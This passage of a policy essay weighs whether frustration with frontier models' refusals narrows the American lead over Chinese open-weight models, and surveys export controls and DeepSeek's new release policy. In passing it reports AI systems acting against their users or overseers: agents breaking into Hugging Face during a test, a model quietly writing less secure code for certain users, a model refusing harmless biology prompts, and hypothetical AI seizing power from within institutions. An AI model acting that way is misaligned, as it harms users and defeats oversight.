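A minor cause could still matter. In the worked model, whose inputs are invented, a rule against offensive output did more harm than good if it shortened the open-weight lag by about a day. Hugging Face's autumn report puts the lag between two and five months. That range is too wide to reveal a one-day change, so neither critics nor defenders of restrictions can use it to prove whether resentment has shortened the frontier companies' lead.

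## Whether a smaller lead for the American companies would make AI safer

Even if resentment shrinks the American companies' lead, the critic has to show that a smaller lead is bad for safety. People who take AI risk seriously disagree about whether it is. Some want a large lead so that the companies in front have time to be careful. Others think a large lead is dangerous because it could give a few companies, or the government that controls them, too much power.

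The word "lead" also refers to two gaps. A better open-weight model from Nvidia would narrow the gap between closed and open models, while a Chinese model trained in secret would narrow the gap between the United States and China.

### What the lead depends on

In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open weights, Dario Amodei attributes the American lead over China mainly to chips. China can make few advanced chips of its own, and he argues that without American ones it can't build more powerful models than the United States. Distillation partly makes up for the shortage. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

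The figures on computing power fit this account. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by Epoch AI that the largest Chinese training runs had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by October 2026, a fifth of the threshold at which California's frontier AI law applies. The extent of distillation is more contested. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国商务部：蒸馏是AI领域通行做法 不应被政治化* reports that American law enforcement and intelligence agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation in September. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that everyone distils, including American companies, and that Washington was protecting a monopoly.

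If chips and distillation largely determine the lead, an engineer who moves from Claude to Kimi changes it very little. The engineer's money might help Moonshot pay for computing power, but it doesn't lift the export controls on chips. Amodei goes further and says that whether American businesses use Chinese models is "certainly irrelevant" to his main fear. His statement counts heavily against the critic's fourth premise, because Anthropic loses money when customers switch to Chinese models and would benefit from calling the switch dangerous.

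### The case for a long lead

The defender on LessWrong thought it unwise to support Chinese models because the United States and China are heading for a race to build superintelligence, and both could end up with a misaligned one. The reasoning is that a company with a six-month lead can delay a new model by two months to fix a fault and still release first, while a company with a one-month lead would lose first place by doing the same.

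A lead over China gives a single American company less room to slow down for safety than it gives the country as a whole, because the company's closest rival is usually another American company. Anthropic released Fable 5 without waiting for more precise biology filters, even though the best open-weight models were months behind. The lead would be more useful if the American government slowed all its companies at once, because their main competitors would then be abroad.

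Careless releases by a rival can also weaken the case for caution. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim complained that DeepSeek had released its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. He thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but he worried that such releases strengthen the argument for American companies to cut corners, because one more dangerous model seems to make little difference if others will exist anyway.

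Hashim also worried that nobody can take back an open-weight model. After Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released, people discovered that the image generator could produce child sexual abuse material. It was eventually withdrawn, but copies kept circulating.

Amodei is most afraid that an authoritarian government will build models more powerful than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or impose extreme repression. The most dangerous such model might never be public, because its makers could train it in secret and give it only to the Chinese army and security services. His secondary fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will be misaligned. Open weights add to this second danger because developers can hardly monitor their use and can't withdraw them.

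He opposes a ban on Chinese models for American businesses, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be attackers. The same reasoning applies to most defection. A programmer who writes web pages with GLM-5.2 doesn't make a biological attack more likely, but an engineer who helps build a more capable open-weight model might, because attackers can download it too.

Amodei proposes keeping powerful chips from China, stopping industrial-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The first two would also protect Anthropic's business. Shortly before his statement, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning officials about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model companies stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones. OpenAI still signed the July letter two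 days later, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent holdout, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that because Anthropic sells models to the American government and military, it can't consider AI dangerous in the hands of any state, only in the hands of the wrong one. The firm calls this a position on American policy, not a safety argument. That describes Amodei's main fear fairly, though many in the AI safety community would count permanent repression as a catastrophe. The objection doesn't affect the LessWrong version, in which a misaligned American superintelligence is no better than a Chinese one.

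### The case against concentrated control

Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, claims that nobody can make a general-purpose model impossible to misuse, any more than a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on safe models would therefore have to keep the full versions inside a few companies and give everyone else a narrow, filtered service. People with the full model can study and alter its weights and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows. Others will then try to steal the weights, train a rival model or gain powerful positions at the companies and the agencies that oversee them. Howard fears that the groups with full access could become more powerful than any state.

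He also warns that whoever owns the model people get their information from can censor whatever they like. This part of his argument about power overlaps with the critic's complaint about speech restrictions.

Some of this has since happened. Only vetted partners can use the unrestricted Mythos 5, and the export-control order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off both that model and Fable 5 worldwide. The Next Web calls the order the first export control aimed at particular AI models instead of chips. It points out that restricting one capable model takes the ability away only from people who follow the rules, which was also Anthropic's objection to the order. The 18-day outage was much less serious than the destruction of society that Howard feared, but it shows that access can depend on very few people.

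Howard would regulate the use of models but not their development, on the ground that a model can't cause harm until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer had access to them. Rules for finished products would probably have missed this, even if a test counts as a kind of use. Mishcon de Reya takes the incident as evidence against keeping models closed, because closed models did the damage. The incident seems to count against Howard's proposal too.

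The policy writer Ben Brooks made a more cautious case in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). He objects to an emerging consensus that companies should publish the weights only of models that trail the best closed ones. He argues that this would leave everyone else renting essential technology from a few companies, which he calls "digital feudalism". Access to the weights lets outsiders look for hidden faults, such as propaganda or backdoors in code, before they rely on a model.

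Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse, that people can sometimes remove their refusals very easily, and that a developer may be unable to withdraw them. He also doubts that good open alternatives will always exist, because the best models cost so much to train. His main argument is that governments should allow open models unless there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. In August 2025 he wrote that the best models gave attackers only negligible advantages. By the autumn of 2026 that was no longer true of hacking, so his own standard might now support some restrictions.

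The July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), makes the same case for outside inspection. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) argues that there is no open research ecosystem if the best scientists can reach the frontier only by joining a handful of secretive companies. Lambert had made nearly the same complaint about Fable.

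### Where the two sides part

They disagree most about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Howard expects it to, because most people are not malicious and many more experts could work on protection. The letter's signatories point to open-source software, where outsiders find and fix faults. Amodei thinks wide access is at least as likely to help attackers more, because a capable model might let someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while defences would take years to build even in the best case. Howard's argument is stronger for software, which a company can patch overnight, than for biology, where one attacker could do enormous harm before anyone had a vaccine.

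They also differ about what the leading companies would do with extra time. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that nobody yet knows how to align AI, so hobbyists are not about to ruin something the big companies have under control. Losing the extra months does little harm to safety if the leaders would spend them making models more powerful, but more if they would spend them on testing and repairs, by choice or because a government makes them.

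Howard's argument also assumes that a smaller lead spreads power. Strong open-weight models do spread it, because anyone with the hardware can run them. But if the Chinese government had the best model, it would concentrate power just as much as an American company would, and the public would have even less say over how the model was used. Someone who accepts Howard's argument should therefore welcome strong open-weight models from any country, but has no reason to want China to lead in closed ones.

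*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes both dangers seriously. Its author thinks it is easy to worry too much about terrorists with open models, and fears more that a state such as North Korea could gain the ability to kill billions. Another main concern is that AI systems could seize power from inside influential institutions. The author would still like open models to trail by a year or two so that the world can prepare. By that standard, the present lag of a few months is already much too short, and defection would shorten it further.

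There is more agreement on what to do. Amodei wants mandatory tests before release for the most capable models, open and closed. Brooks would accept a requirement for outside evaluation if it proved necessary. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends openness where developers can manage the risks, and public investment in monitoring and responding to misuse. An AI safety organisation could support all of this without deciding how long the American lead should be.

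### Whether Chinese models are plainer about refusals

The critic expected Chinese models to be "cut-and-dry" about what they will and won't discuss. Their forbidden political subjects are fairly predictable, because the government largely sets them, but the models also refuse non-political requests. Kimi K2.6, for example, refused most of the harmless biology prompts in RefusalBench.

A model can also give a misleading answer, which an engineer would notice less easily than a refusal. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The centre had orders to look for foreign influence in rival countries' models, so it wasn't a neutral judge, but the difference is large.

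Two months later, CrowdStrike found that political references in a request could also make DeepSeek-R1's code less secure. The model wrote code with serious security flaws 19 per cent of the time when the request contained nothing political, and about 27 per cent of the time when the request mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected an accidental side effect of political training. To the user, though, the result resembles what Anthropic planned for Fable, since the model gives worse help to certain people without telling them. The finding also supports Brooks, because CrowdStrike could run the downloaded model on its own and test it without DeepSeek's permission.

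These restrictions may grow if the critic's prediction comes true. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which Beijing loosens its control over AI companies when it feels technologically weak and reasserts ideological control when it feels strong. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave Beijing confidence, though the weak economy was a reason to keep control loose. Engineers who helped Chinese models catch up could therefore be helping to make them more restricted.

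### China restricts dangerous abilities

In late 2026 Chinese developers also began to limit what their models can do. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the hacking functions of Hy4 before its release and that Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Z.ai still published the weights of GLM-5.3, after carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems.

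A developer that publishes the weights has to build such limits into the model itself, for example by removing material on attacks from its training data. Xiaojian Li, who founded the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that this is a good balance between cost and effectiveness but can't eliminate the risk. Removing that material could also hurt defenders, because the model might then be worse at the kind of analysis Hugging Face needed, although the new models reportedly have better defensive skills.

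The government was moving in the same direction. On 16 October, in Announcement No. 48 of 2026, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of export controls. The Ministry of Commerce said in a published Q&A that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code with AI and require a licence for technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. According to ChinaTalk, exporters would also need a licence for the weights and private source code of a large model that meets any one of three tests: at least 10²⁶ training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place among the world's top ten on some measure. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models above the size limit, but reports that the rule would apply only to models also trained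 on "important data", a category tied to national security.

The draft restricts open weights much less than this suggests. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases. Technology that is already public would be exempt. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and programming interfaces. Exporters had to register from the day of the announcement. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week.

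The proposal therefore didn't stop open releases, but it would give Beijing a way to stop them later. ChinaTalk thinks the government is using the registrations to learn what it should license. ChinaTalk also classes the rules on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property, whereas the ministry stresses safety. People who accused Anthropic of using safety as a cover for competition could make the same accusation about these rules.

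DeepSeek went further on 3 December with a document called *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*. As recently as July, AiF's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* (2026) recalls, its founder Liang Wenfeng had told investors that even the company's most powerful models would be open. The new policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. ITHome's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* summarises its three levels:

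| Level | Ability compared with other models | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Allowed |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Risk analysis, strict mitigation, explicit approval and tests without safeguards; DeepSeek considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Not allowed unless DeepSeek can show and record a sufficient margin of safety |

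Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will make the comparison separately for each area of risk, so a model that is mediocre overall could reach L3 for hacking alone. The company will also decide separately whether to offer a model online. It hasn't closed any particular model.

This is a large change for DeepSeek, which Hashim had criticised a year earlier for reporting no tests. But the company will judge its own models, and Actualno (2026) reports that its red lines rest mainly on expert judgement. Actualno also cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety tests for only 3.6 per cent of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies.

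Another weakness of the levels is that they measure a model against what others have already published. If a less careful company releases the weights of a model that is good at designing viruses, DeepSeek can treat a slightly weaker model as L1, on the reasoning that it adds little danger. But this lets the most permissive developer in the world set the standard for DeepSeek's easiest category.

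### Fewer unrestricted alternatives

An engineer's threat to leave Claude over its refusals is credible only if there is a better model to switch to. If the developers of the strongest Chinese models don't release the weights, or the models lack the ability the engineer wanted, leaving becomes less attractive. Frontier companies then risk less by annoying their customers, and the AI safety community has less reason to worry that weapons restrictions will drive people to Chinese models.

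The change also alters the earlier worked model, whose inputs are invented. In that model, a rule against offensive output reached its break-even point when resentment of it shortened a 4-month lag by about a day. If Chinese developers held back dangerous abilities for long enough to double the lag to 8 months, the break-even point would be (7.9 − d) × 101 = 7.9 × 100, so d would be about 0.078 months, or a little over two days. The rule could cause twice as much defection before it did more harm than good, and it would probably cause less, because defectors would have fewer places to go.

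This effect is much weaker for speech restrictions than for hacking and biology. Someone who wants rude jokes or political arguments doesn't need a frontier model, and DeepSeek's policy would let it publish less capable ones. American and European companies publish weights too. Inc. Russia notes that if DeepSeek closes its best models, businesses that must keep their data in-house will still have other open-weight suppliers. But one supplier it lists, Alibaba, has already withheld the weights of its flagship model.

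Models that people have already downloaded limit the effect further. No Chinese rule or company policy can remove GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 from the computers that hold them, and the draft export controls exempt technology that is already public. Anyone with a copy can train these models further, as Harvey did with K3. A security team that saved a copy for emergencies and an attacker who has one can both keep using it, whatever DeepSeek decides.

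But a saved copy falls further behind with each new closed model. Hugging Face needed a model that could read an attack log, and an old one will probably do that for years, but a programmer who wants the best available help with code will find the old model less attractive every few months. If Chinese developers stop releasing their best weights, the threat of defection will fade gradually, lasting longest among people whose work doesn't require the newest model.
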